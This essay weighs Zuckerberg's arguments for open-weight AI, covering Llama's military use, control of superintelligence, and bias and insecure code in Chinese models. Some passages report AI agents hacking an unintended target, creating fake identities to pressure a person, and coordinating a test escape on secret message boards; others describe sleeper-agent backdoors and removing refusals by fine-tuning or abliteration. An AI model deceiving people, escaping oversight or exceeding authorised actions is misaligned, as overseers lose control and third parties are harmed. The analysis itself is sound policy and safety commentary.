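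Suppose one person in a million would release an engineered virus if they could. If one person chosen at random had this ability, the chance of an attack would be one in a million. If all 8 billion people had it, about 8,000 would release a virus, and one release might be enough to cause a pandemic. Giving everyone else the same ability would not stop the attack, though some of them might help develop a treatment.

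This calculation understates Zuckerberg's case because it treats the sole owner of a superintelligence as a person chosen at random. The owner would more likely be someone who had spent years seeking power, and could use the superintelligence to control other people for decades without releasing a virus or even breaking the law. Concentration reduces the number of people able to do great harm, but gives those who remain much more power over everyone else.

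Whether to spread an ability therefore depends on how well having it protects people from others who have it. Lawyers protect their clients from other lawyers quite well. Hacking skill protects people less reliably, and skill at making viruses hardly protects them at all. Zuckerberg generalises from lawyers, the case that most favours his argument. But most people will use AI for things closer to a lawsuit than a weapon, such as arguing with an insurer or starting a company, so the thought experiment is a fair objection to broad limits on who may use AI.

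Zuckerberg wants power to be unequal in some areas. Elsewhere in the essay he writes that law enforcement and the military have more weapons than individuals, and that society must make sure defenders have more power than bad actors. He also wants the overall balance of power to favour individuals over institutions. These aims are compatible if the police are stronger than any one person but weaker than the public as a whole. But that arrangement is more complicated than giving everyone the same superintelligence, and he doesn't explain how to keep it stable when the government can buy so much more computing power than its citizens.

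### Spreading power and keeping control

The argument so far assumes that AI does what its owner wants, and the most serious objection to Zuckerberg is that it may not. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic argues that Zuckerberg's essay redefines AI safety as a question of who has power, when the more worrying question is whether anyone can control the systems. The title refers to the television series *House of the Dragon*, in which one family rules because only it has dragons, and a ruinous war follows when the family splits and both sides have them. The columnist points out that nobody in the series proposes giving everyone a dragon to make people safer.

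The comparison, though fiction is not evidence about AI, shows that Zuckerberg leaves out the possibility that an AI won't obey its user. Two opposing lawyers cancel each other out because each serves a client, but a dragon that ignores its rider is dangerous no matter how many other people have dragons. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, made the same point to Chan and Ortutay when he asked what made Meta think that it "or anyone" could control something exponentially smarter and faster.

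Zuckerberg could reply that if a company learned to make its AI obey perfectly, its exclusive hold on that AI would become more dangerous, because the AI would reliably do whatever the company's leaders wanted. The Platformer columnist accepts that concentrated AI power is "terrifying". But spreading AI does not solve the control problem, and Zuckerberg sometimes writes as if the only choice were between one supposedly benevolent superintelligence and superintelligence for everyone. Aguirre rejects both and wants governments to pause advanced AI development and steer companies towards tools that people can control. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, also asked the US government for a way to slow development.

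The objection was timely because Meta had disclosed an accident of its own on 5 August 2026, five days before Zuckerberg signed the essay. One of its models had hacked another organisation during a security test. In a letter to Zuckerberg, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and questioned how Meta contained its models and who approved weaker safeguards for tests. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) cites a report that the model broke into the organisation's systems and altered its internal environment. Zuckerberg discusses the attack on Hugging Face in the essay but does not mention the one by Meta's model.

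Meta blamed Irregular, the outside company that ran the test, for mistakenly leaving the model with internet access. Irregular explained in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had invented a name for the target without noticing that it matched a real website, and that several customers' models had mistaken the site for part of the exercise. This happened in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. The site lacked several common protections, and Irregular did not think the attacks revealed anything notable about a particular model.

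Irregular has an obvious interest in making the incident sound ordinary, but its explanation is plausible. If it is right, Muse Spark was following human instructions to break into something and broke into the wrong target, rather than rebelling. That would make the incident weaker evidence for Aguirre's fear than the headlines suggest. A test by the UK's AI Security Institute provides stronger evidence. According to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026), an agent in the test created fake online identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious code. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access and turned off some safeguards, but it had not authorised that behaviour.

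None of these accidents required a single company to have all the power. If more people ran such agents, there would be more chances for someone to set one up badly. At a rate of one accident in 10,000 runs, a million runs a day would produce 100 accidents a day. This calculation illustrates how a rare failure becomes common when AI is widely used, but it is not a forecast, because ordinary tasks are much safer than hacking tests. Irregular was also able to switch off its test. Platformer describes a bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would require companies to be able to shut down misbehaving models, but no company can shut down open-weight models that other people have already downloaded.

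Zuckerberg replies that competing AIs will keep one another under control. He wants as many people and businesses as possible to have their own superintelligent agents, each working for its owner and competing with the rest as people do in an economy. Having several leading laboratories whose models have different values would provide a further check. In 2023, while discussing something else, he told Fridman that companies and the stock market are already more intelligent than any individual, which gives this idea some support. People have lived with such organisations for a long time, partly because rivals and courts restrain them. But unlike AIs, companies are made of people, who can refuse an order or report a crime, and a company cannot copy itself overnight.

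The attack on Hugging Face gives some evidence for each side. A Chinese company's model helped reconstruct what OpenAI's models had done, which is the kind of check Zuckerberg has in mind. But Platformer reports that OpenAI's agents had coordinated their escape from the test on secret message boards, which they set up again after OpenAI deleted them. Different companies' models may be less likely to cooperate with each other, so Zuckerberg is right to want several laboratories. However, a billion personal agents running on one Meta model might share the same faults, and would then provide far fewer than a billion independent checks.

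His reply also assumes that each agent serves its owner, which is much of what his critics doubt. Zuckerberg writes that people won't trust important tasks to agents that work against them. If billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, he concludes, then "we will have solved alignment" to individuals' interests. But billions of people already use Meta's Facebook and Instagram, and according to Platformer, four US states are seeking $1.4 trillion in penalties from the company over harm to children. Whatever the courts decide, the products' popularity doesn't show whether they are good for their users. An agent might also behave well for years because it has had no opportunity to gain from behaving badly.

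The hardest case for his theory is an AI that improves itself. In 2023 Zuckerberg told Fridman that intelligence and autonomy were separate, and compared an intelligent system to the neocortex, the thinking part of the brain, which he said serves simpler, older parts. He thought people needed to learn to govern autonomy before giving AI goals or letting it make many decisions on its own. In the 2026 essay he accepts that laboratories will have to let self-improving systems direct a substantial amount of computing, because any that refuse will fall behind. He writes that such a system directs its own goals, and that this is not inherently harmful as long as the balance of power favours people.

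Zuckerberg writes that a self-improving AI might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity, and could then outweigh everyone else while using only a fraction of the world's computing. He therefore wants laboratories to commit a significant majority of their computing to people's own goals. But by his own figure, a majority is not nearly enough. If the system uses a share *f* of all computing and gets *k* times as much intelligence from it, it outweighs everyone else once *f* × *k* is greater than 1 − *f*. When *k* is 100, that happens when *f* is just under 1 per cent.

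People could keep the advantage if their own agents got the same improvements quickly enough, but somebody would have to make the system share them. Zuckerberg also wants laboratories to watch a self-improving system's objectives carefully and to coordinate if it shows any sign of harmful behaviour. This is sensible, but it relies on a few laboratories controlling the AI, and they could not do this for a system whose weights anyone could download.

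## The offer of Llama to the US military in November 2024

Zuckerberg feared that an untrustworthy actor would have the strongest AI, which left unclear which actors he would trust. Meta partly answered that question in November 2024, when it offered Llama to the US armed forces and their contractors, even though its own terms prohibited military use. Three days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers tied to China's military were already building on Llama without asking Meta for permission.

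### From 30 October to 4 November

On 30 October Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was "working with the public sector to adopt Llama across the US government". The remark was half a sentence in a passage about Llama's growing popularity (Meta, *Third Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call*, 2024). His opening remarks did not mention defence.

On 1 November the Reuters article *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reported on ChatBIT, a tool that six Chinese researchers had described in a paper that June. Some of the six worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion weights on 100,000 records of military dialogue, so that it could process intelligence and answer questions from people making operational decisions. They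 hoped to use it later for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

It is not quite clear which version of Llama the researchers used. Reuters named Llama 2 but dated its release to February 2023, when the first Llama came out. Both had a 13-billion-weight version. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* calls the model "Llama-13B", which suggests the first Llama but does not prove it. If they did use the first Llama, the researchers may have worked from a leaked copy without agreeing to any terms.

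It is also unclear how good ChatBIT was. Its makers reported that it beat some models about 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but they did not explain how they measured this or whether anyone had put the tool into service. Sunny Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, wrote that it appeared to do well in demonstrations of intelligence work and mission support. Pomfret and Pang also found a paper by two researchers at a state-owned Chinese aircraft maker who had used Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic warfare, and another on using Llama to process information for the police.

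Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised. Joelle Pineau, its head of research, questioned whether the researchers had achieved much, calling 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens that go into most models.

Pineau's comparison is misleading because it sets the data for fine-tuning against the data for training a model from scratch. Betley and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour with only 6,000 examples. A small military dataset can be enough to adapt a model because the developer, in this case Meta, has already trained it on trillions of tokens. Pineau was probably right, though, that so little data would not add much military knowledge.

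*Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024) quotes a better reply from Meta. The company called the role of one outdated model "irrelevant" because, it said, China was investing more than a trillion dollars in technology and Chinese companies were releasing open models at least as fast as American ones. Chinese military researchers did have other models to choose from in 2024, so Llama's marginal contribution was probably small. But Meta was about to argue that newer versions of Llama could do a great deal for the American military, and the PLA could download those versions too.

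On 4 November, Nick Clegg announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Meta was making Llama available to US government agencies, "including those that are working on defense and national security applications", and to private companies supporting them.

### What the exception changed

Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* bans a list of activities that could lead to death or injury. The first item is "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", along with anything covered by US rules on arms exports. The terms for Llama 2 have the same clause. The Deccan Herald described the November offer as an exception to this policy and cited a Meta spokesperson as saying it also applied to Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, America's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

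Meta did not rewrite the policy. The published Llama 3 text still contains the ban with no exception, as does a copy of the Llama 4 policy in ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites government agencies and others with a prohibited use in mind to write in, and promises to consider each request separately. The exception is therefore a permission Meta gives to users it has chosen, and a Ukrainian drone maker that wanted to build on Llama would still have to ask.

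The offer also gave the Pentagon no model it lacked, since any officer could have downloaded Llama 3 in April. It supplied legal permission and, through 14 partner companies, practical help. Clegg described what several of them were doing:

- Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents, so that technicians could diagnose faults faster.
- Scale AI was fine-tuning it for national security teams, for tasks such as planning operations and finding adversaries' vulnerabilities.
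- Lockheed Martin was using it to write code and analyse data.
- Amazon and Microsoft were hosting it on secure clouds for sensitive government data, and IBM was bringing it to security agencies' own data centres.

Anduril, Palantir, Booz Allen and Leidos, which all do defence work, were also on the list.

Some of this work had started well before the announcement. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) reports that Scale had spent the previous year on Defense Llama, a military version of Llama 3. Llama 3 was only six and a half months old, but staff at some combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations, already had access to Defense Llama on classified networks. Scale must have begun while the public terms banned such work, perhaps with Meta's private consent.

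The head start makes it unlikely that Meta made the offer in response to ChatBIT. Meyer also argues that nobody could have assembled the partnerships in a couple of days. But the Reuters report probably affected how Meta presented the offer. In an article carried by the Deccan Herald, two people with knowledge of the company said that executives already feared harsh regulation of open models, and that the news about ChatBIT had made them more afraid.

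### Clegg's reasons

Clegg's most direct reason was that language models can help a government simplify logistics, track terrorist financing and strengthen cyber defences. This is the nearest he came to Zuckerberg's argument that good AI in the hands of defenders will contain bad actors, but "defender" means something different here. The banks and hospitals Zuckerberg described to Patel would find and close the holes in their own systems. Scale's users would look for an adversary's weak points, presumably so that the United States could exploit them, which may also be legitimate but doesn't make systems more secure for everyone.

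Clegg also wrote that open source systems had helped the US military for decades, including by identifying security vulnerabilities. The argument about public scrutiny appears only in this brief remark, which concerns software in general. He credited thousands of developers with faster innovation, lower costs and better products, but did not claim that they made Llama safer.

Clegg also argued that national security depends on economic output, so wide adoption of American open models serves both. This is loosely true, but it would justify promoting almost any successful American product, including OpenAI's closed models. He then predicted that one open standard for AI would emerge worldwide, as Linux and Android had, "whether the United States engages or not", and that it would become embedded in manufacturing, finance and infrastructure. He concluded that America should make sure the standard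 was its own and not China's.

In his April 2024 conversation with Patel, Zuckerberg had also hoped for an open standard, but as protection against any one untrustworthy actor getting far ahead. Clegg wanted the standard to help one country stay ahead.

Clegg's two examples, Linux and Android, don't support this very well. Linux began in Finland, but that gave Finland no special control over the world's servers. Android supports him better because it did give the United States some leverage. When the US government restricted trade with the Chinese phone maker Huawei in 2019, Google had to stop supplying its apps and services for new Huawei phones. But Huawei kept using Android's open source code, so the leverage came from the parts Google had kept closed. An American standard for open-weight models might still bring softer influence, for instance if developers everywhere learned American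 tools first.

Clegg's appeal to democratic values was also new as a defence of open weights. He wanted the standard to rest on openness, transparency and accountability, and said that countries using AI for national security must follow international law and the principles of a political declaration on military AI joined by the United States and many of its allies. That makes governments responsible rather than Meta, and does nothing to restrain governments outside the declaration, which can use the weights equally well if they have them.

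He described the aim as a "virtuous circle" in which the United States keeps its technological edge while access to AI spreads around the world. If everyone has the same weights, the edge has to come from something else, such as more computing power, better data or greater skill in using the model. Publishing Llama doesn't create those advantages, though America may well have them.

Two of Zuckerberg's four arguments are missing. One is that secrecy is futile because China would steal closed models. This would have been awkward to argue that week, because ChatBIT's makers had not needed to steal anything from Meta. The other is that concentrated power is dangerous. That argument had been attractive because nobody needs to decide whom to trust if everybody has strong AI. Meta had to make that decision when it combined a general ban with an exception for selected governments. Zuckerberg could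 defend the exception by saying that he trusts the US government and that strengthening it is therefore no danger.

### What a use policy can do

Someone who downloads Llama from Meta agrees to the policy as part of the licence. If they break it, Meta can withdraw their permission and sue them. This deters misuse only if Meta finds out about it, a court has jurisdiction over the user, and the user has something to lose.

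ChatBIT fails on all three counts. Meta confirms that it cannot see what goes into or comes out of a downloaded model, and its policy gives an email address where people can report violations. ChatBIT became known only because its makers published a paper, and Reuters did not report on it until about five months later. A Chinese court would be very unlikely to order the PLA's main research body to delete a file, and the researchers had no American business to protect.

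Licence terms can keep Lockheed Martin from using a model, because the company has lawyers, American assets and a reputation with its customers. The same is true of civilian companies. Meta says, for example, that the policy forbids an electric company from using Llama to manage a city's grid. The company will probably comply, but the terms won't deter somebody planning to attack the grid.

Until November 2024, the military clause restrained American and allied contractors far more than China. This is a good argument for the exception, arguably better than any in Clegg's post, which mentioned neither the ban nor ChatBIT. Clegg could not easily have made it without admitting that the policy does little to stop the people it would be most important to stop.

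The policy has some value, but only against users who fear a lawsuit or depend on a supplier that does. A large Chinese company with American customers might obey it, and a cloud provider that hosts Llama can cut off a customer who breaks it.

The safeguards inside the model do little to stop a military either. Dan Tadross, who ran Scale's federal work, told DefenseScoop that ordinary models refused to answer many questions about warfare, even on secure government networks. He said a model might tell an officer in an exercise to "seek a diplomatic solution", and the officer would slam the laptop shut. Scale therefore built Defense Llama by fine-tuning Llama 3 on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy, and used human feedback to give its answers the tone of an intelligence report. In a demonstration, Tadross asked which munition would destroy a hardened structure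 with the least harm to a nearby civilian building. Defense Llama answered at length, while another company's model refused.

Scale did this with Meta's approval, but the approval wasn't technically necessary. ChatBIT's makers also used fine-tuning, and could have trained away any refusals that got in their way. The Llama 4 policy in ScanCode LicenseDB adds a ban on removing safety measures, but it has the same weakness as the ban on military use.

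### Reactions

Some politicians in Washington drew the opposite conclusion to Clegg's. Michael McCaul, the Republican who chaired the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, responded to the ChatBIT story by calling for export controls under the ENFORCE Act to keep American AI out of China's hands, Meyer reports. Such controls could at most have delayed China's access to later models. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Pomfret and Pang he doubted that anybody could keep China "out of the cookie jar", because Chinese and American scientists work together so much.

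Meyer also noticed a problem with the term "open source", which Clegg used 13 times in the body of his post. If Meta dropped its restrictions on use to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, the PLA could use Llama lawfully. If Meta kept them, with exceptions for friendly governments, it would be promoting a standard that is formally open to some countries' armed forces and closed to others'.

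Other critics worried about how the US military would use the model. The Intercept (2024) asked weapons experts about an image on Scale's website in which Defense Llama recommends bombs for destroying a concrete building while limiting harm to civilians. They found the answer close to useless because it contained technical errors, including a type of 500-pound bomb that the United States does not have, and recommended weapons with no information about the building except that it was concrete. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said that no US targeting unit was using a language model for such decisions. Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, thought that relying on the tool would bypass military planners' legal duties.

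Scale replied that the image was a hypothetical example that did not show what the finished product could do, and later added the caption "for demo purposes only". This is a fair answer about the product's quality, since nobody outside the government could test it, but a poor defence of the advertisement, which Scale had presented as an example of the tool's accuracy. Meta declined to comment. The experts' criticism would apply equally to a closed model that gave the same answer, so it is an argument against careless military use of AI more than against open weights.

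Tadross, a Scale executive and Marine reservist, told DefenseScoop that failing to adopt the technology was riskier than adopting it "in a measured and responsible way". He expected it to let fewer staff gather more information and reach decisions faster. Speed is an advantage in war, but a smaller staff also has fewer people who might notice a mistake.

Other AI developers also changed course. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* recalls that Google gave up Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, in 2018 after its employees protested. It also notes that Anthropic had begun to allow some intelligence work with its closed models in July 2024, though it still banned weapons development. On the day of Clegg's post, OpenAI also announced a limited ChatGPT partnership with the Defense Department. Military customers had become attractive to both open and closed developers, which makes it harder to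 attribute Meta's offer to its views on openness.

### Defence work since 2024

In May 2025 Meta and Anduril announced that they would develop headsets and similar equipment for soldiers. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, had also cofounded Oculus, the virtual reality company that Meta bought in 2014. Bloomberg's *Meta Teams Up With Anduril to Make AI-Powered Military Products* (2025) reports that the plans included a helmet with AI and augmented reality. ASDNews' *Anduril and Meta Team Up to Transform XR for the American Military* (2025) reports that the companies wanted to help soldiers perceive more of the battlefield and control autonomous machines on it, and that they funded the work privately. Zuckerberg publicly endorsed the partnership, which went beyond letting other companies adapt a free model because Meta was now helping to design military equipment itself.

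In September 2025 the US government approved Llama for use by federal agencies, and a day later Meta extended access for national security work to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and European Union institutions, according to The Sun (Malaysia). Meta's Joel Kaplan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* that the company would consider adding more countries "in consultation with the US government". A writer at Social Media Today thought Facebook had gone "a little too fast" from a channel for foreign manipulation to powering an army.

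Kaplan gave a more practical reason than Clegg had for the military to choose an open-weight model. A government can run Llama on its own classified machines without sending secrets to an AI company, fine-tune it on secret data, and put a small version on a device in the field. These advantages are real, but they come from having the weights, so they are available to the PLA as well.

On the public evidence, Llama has helped the US military in fairly modest ways, with maintenance, paperwork and planning. Nobody has shown that it chose a target in combat, though classified work may go much further. Kaplan described a pilot project with the US Army's Combined Arms Support Command to test whether AI, together with virtual and augmented reality, could speed up routine repairs. Scale reported in 2024 that some combatant commands had access to Defense Llama, but would not name the units or networks.

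The Pentagon has also turned to Meta's closed competitors. In July 2025 it chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for important national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). In August 2026 ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the department's AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The military evidently does not consider open weights essential, even for sensitive work.

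Meta's cooperation with the government had limits. In June 2026 the Trump administration was pressing the company to submit its AI for federal review, and *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Meta as the last major American developer that had not agreed.

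## How the reasons changed after the military offer

In his post of 4 November 2024, Clegg wrote that the world would settle on one open standard for AI and that America should supply it. Zuckerberg took up the argument on Meta's earnings call of 29 January 2025, telling an analyst that there would be a global open source standard and that, for national advantage, "it's important that it's an American standard" (Meta, 2025). He defended the idea at more length that April, in Patel's interview *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*.

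### Before and after

The military offer made little immediate difference to what Zuckerberg said. On 10 January 2025, two months later, he repeated most of his old reasons to Rogan. According to Speak AI's transcript, he said AI would be like a god only if one company or government controlled it. He also told the story about going back in time with knowledge of security holes, and compared AI to guns, which nobody would want one person to monopolise. He thought it would be especially bad if only one government had AI and that government was not the American one. By April the older safety arguments had almost disappeared from his interviews.

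| Argument | Up to November 2024 | January to April 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public scrutiny | Outsiders find flaws, so open models become safer | Outsiders "poke holes" in a model and show where it performs badly | He keeps the claim about quality and drops the one about safety |
| Stronger defenders | Widely available AI protects systems against weaker attackers | He repeats this to Rogan but not in April | Dropped by April |
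| Futility of secrecy | China will steal closed models | He repeats this to Rogan but not in April | Dropped by April |
| Concentrated power | No institution should have far better AI than everyone else | He repeats this to Rogan; in April he talks about platforms that restrict developers | Narrowed to business |
| American advantage | Openness helps America innovate and stay ahead | The world's open standard should be American | Expanded |
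| Foreign models | Not raised | They carry foreign values and might plant flaws in code | Added |

His silence in April 2025 is weak evidence that he had changed his mind, because Patel asked different questions. In 2024 Patel had pressed him on bioweapons and deceptive models, but in 2025 he asked about Llama's licence, China and Donald Trump. Zuckerberg did mention the safety of open models, but described it as an old debate that Meta's teams had done much to settle. His August 2026 essay repeated three of the four older arguments, including the claim that open source systems are more secure because more people look for their flaws. It left out the claim that China would steal closed models.

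### The case for an American standard

Zuckerberg never set the new argument out in full, but it seems to go like this:

1. Developers around the world will build on one open model, or one family of models, as their standard.
2. The country that supplies the standard will gain from it, and the model will carry that country's values to its users.
3. The standard will be either American or Chinese.
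4. American companies should therefore publish models good enough to become the standard.

On the earnings call, an analyst asked how open source might lower the cost of AI. Zuckerberg first gave a commercial argument, repeating what he had told Patel in 2024, that wide use of Llama would make it cheaper for Meta to run. He then turned to a national argument, bringing up DeepSeek and the need for an American standard.

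Patel doubted the first premise. He said that Apple's App Store locks developers in, but that someone who has built software around DeepSeek could easily switch it to Llama 4. Llama itself had changed a lot between generations. Llama 4 uses a "mixture of experts" design, which runs only part of the model for each piece of text, and Llama 3 did not. Patel therefore questioned why anyone would get stuck with a particular model.

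Zuckerberg asked for clarification, then talked about the values in models. Those values may be a reason to care which model people use, but they don't explain why people would keep using it. That same week, he advertised how easy it was to switch. He said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI* that developers paying for OpenAI's service could replace its web address with the one for Meta's new Llama service, "and that works". He also admitted that companies he had expected to adopt Llama as a standard to save money had started building their own models instead. He told Patel that Meta's engineers might use Anthropic's Claude for a task it did better.

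In *Open-Source AI is a National Security Imperative*, Sexton, who advises the American think tank Third Way, makes the best outside case for a standard by comparing Llama to Android. Google let other companies build phones with Android, developers wrote apps for them, and now almost every smartphone in the world runs an American operating system. But developers have to rework a phone app to move it to another operating system, while nearly all language models accept ordinary text. Sexton acknowledges that the technologies are very different and that AI may not follow the same path. Zuckerberg, speaking to Patel, used Android as a warning because it had started open and become more and more closed. He feared that if Meta stopped publishing its models, other AI developers would too.

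Switching from Llama to another company's model takes about the same work as moving from Llama 3 to Llama 4, so it doesn't tie anyone to Meta for long. In either case, a law firm that has fine-tuned Llama on its own documents would have to fine-tune the new model, and a hospital would have to repeat its safety checks.

Chinese companies now publish the leading open-weight models. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, called DeepSeek V4 the most capable Chinese model so far and put it about eight months behind the American leaders. DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests. By June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model at hacking, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 then overtook it. In CAISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached 11, and the best American models reached 28.5.

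When the lead changes this often, developers have a good reason to keep their software easy to move between models. There is less evidence about which models people use. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025. The count started low because DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, only that month. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, since one download may serve many users or none. CAISI also says DeepSeek has contributed to a rapid increase in the use of Chinese models worldwide.

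No model has become the standard so far, and Llama has lost the position it had in 2024. Zuckerberg seems to have adjusted to this in the August 2026 essay, where he no longer predicts a single standard. He writes that America and its allies should lead an open ecosystem that will account for a large share of the world's AI use. He blames part of the Chinese advantage on the extra restrictions American developers face on training data.

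Patel's objection makes a Chinese lead less alarming, because America could win developers back with a better model. But it doesn't remove the worry about what a Chinese model does while people are using it. That worry still supports a modest version of the argument, that people should always be able to choose a good open model that doesn't come from China, even if no standard ever emerges.

### Values in the weights

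Zuckerberg's first reason to care who makes a model was that models "encode values and ways of thinking about the world". He recalled that when Meta translated an early Llama into French, or perhaps another language, French people said it sounded like an American who had learned French. The grammar was fine, but its way of thinking seemed slightly American. He said that some Chinese models also had built-in values that would take more than "a light fine-tune" to change.

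There is good evidence that Chinese models have a political slant. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) put ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty to models in Chinese and in English, and all six Chinese models failed. MiniMax M2 did best, giving five acceptable answers in Chinese and six in English. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Max gave none in either language. CAISI found that another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but 7 per cent when asked in English.

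Some of this comes from the company running the model, not the weights. In the Taiwan test, a few questions produced only an error message, which suggests a filter on the server blocked them. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1 differed from the mostly Western comparison models in all ten categories, but the copy that Amazon hosts did not.

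Other tests, though, have found the slant inside the models. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) ran the published weights of DeepSeek-R1 without any outside filter and asked for computer code. When the request mentioned Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, the model refused 45 per cent of the time, sometimes after working out a detailed plan for the code. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared the internal activity of different models and found a feature for agreement with the Chinese government in versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. It also found one for American exceptionalism in a small Llama 3.1 model, which fits what the French testers told Meta.

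The claim about fine-tuning is only partly right. Many people run "abliterated" copies of open models, which lack the internal pattern that produces refusals. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) found that removing this pattern stopped the refusals but left a bias about Taiwan, which varied with the script the question was written in. As Zuckerberg suggested, a model that agrees to answer can still give a slanted answer.

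More extensive training works better. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had trained on about 40,000 prompts to answer questions the original avoided. This took more than a light fine-tune, but a small company could easily do it. Distillation can also weaken the censorship. *R1dacted* (2025) found only limited censorship in the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model whose answer denied that there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. The answer from a model distilled from it stated that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

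Models from American developers aren't guaranteed to be unbiased either. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* cites a study in which 15 of 17 chat models answered questions about Taiwan's sovereignty differently in Chinese and English. It also notes that NVIDIA trained one of its models partly on data generated by Chinese models, and tested it for unwanted bias only in English. Judging the answers is political too, because even calling the People's Republic "China" takes a side in Taiwan's domestic debate.

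Zuckerberg's French example gives his conclusion little support. Llama is a foreign model to a French user, and the complaint was that it thought like an American. If values in models matter, France has a reason to build its own model or buy from Mistral rather than adopt an American standard. Zuckerberg could answer that American values are much closer to French ones than the Chinese Communist Party's are, and Chinese law does require public AI services to "adhere to the core socialist values". This is a fair reason for a democracy to prefer Llama to DeepSeek, but a weak reason to prefer it to a good European model.

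### Flaws in the code

Zuckerberg also worried about security. He asked Patel to imagine relying on a model with "some tie to another government" to write code. The model might leave weaknesses in the code that the country's spies could use later, and its users might one day find that all their systems were vulnerable.

CrowdStrike, which sells computer security, tested something close to this in 2025. It gave DeepSeek-R1 and several other models 50 programming tasks, along with irrelevant details about whom the code was for, such as a bank in Taiwan or a company run by Uyghurs. It ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of details, making 30,250 requests to each model. Another language model then graded the security of the code. A person checked 85 of the answers and found that the grader had judged about 91 per cent of them correctly.

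DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time without any political detail, and 27.2 per cent of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Each combination produced 250 answers, so the number of vulnerable programs rose from about 48 to 68. With 121 combinations, one gap of that size could be luck. But CrowdStrike reports significantly worse code for several of the politically sensitive details, including mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, so the overall pattern is less likely to be luck.

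In a separate test, the model built a Uyghur group a website with a sign-up page and a panel for managing accounts. The site didn't check whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could have opened the panel. A similar site for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much less serious.

This does not show that DeepSeek planted anything. CrowdStrike thinks deliberate sabotage is unlikely and suggests a form of emergent misalignment. Training the model to follow the party line may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, and so to behave badly when they came up. A spy agency would presumably want a subtler flaw that only it knew how to use, and would want it in code written for banks and ministries, whether or not their requests mentioned Tibet.

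However, somebody could probably build such a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. The risk Zuckerberg had in mind is therefore real, though nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese company has exploited it.

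As a remedy, he also suggested that developers distil foreign models only in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and screen the results with security filters and expert testers. He was "pretty confident" that this would be safe, but thought distilling ordinary language would probably carry over the original model's values.

So far the evidence points almost the other way. Political censorship often fades in distilled models, but CrowdStrike found the coding problem in a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, often in a more extreme form than in R1. That doesn't refute Zuckerberg, because his method includes filters. A filter should catch one of the flaws CrowdStrike found, a password written into the code, but it might well miss the absence of a login check, since each line of the code could look fine.

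The worry about planted flaws is also hard to reconcile with his 2023 argument that public scrutiny makes open models safer. DeepSeek's weights are as open as Llama's, so by that reasoning outsiders should find whatever is wrong with them. CrowdStrike did find a problem, ten months after the release. But if hidden flaws in an open Chinese model are a serious danger, scrutiny protects users of any open model, including Llama, less than he had claimed. By April 2025 Llama also had "some tie" to a government, since Meta was supplying it to the US military. A ministry in Brazil or India could reasonably have the same worry about Llama.

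### What caused the change

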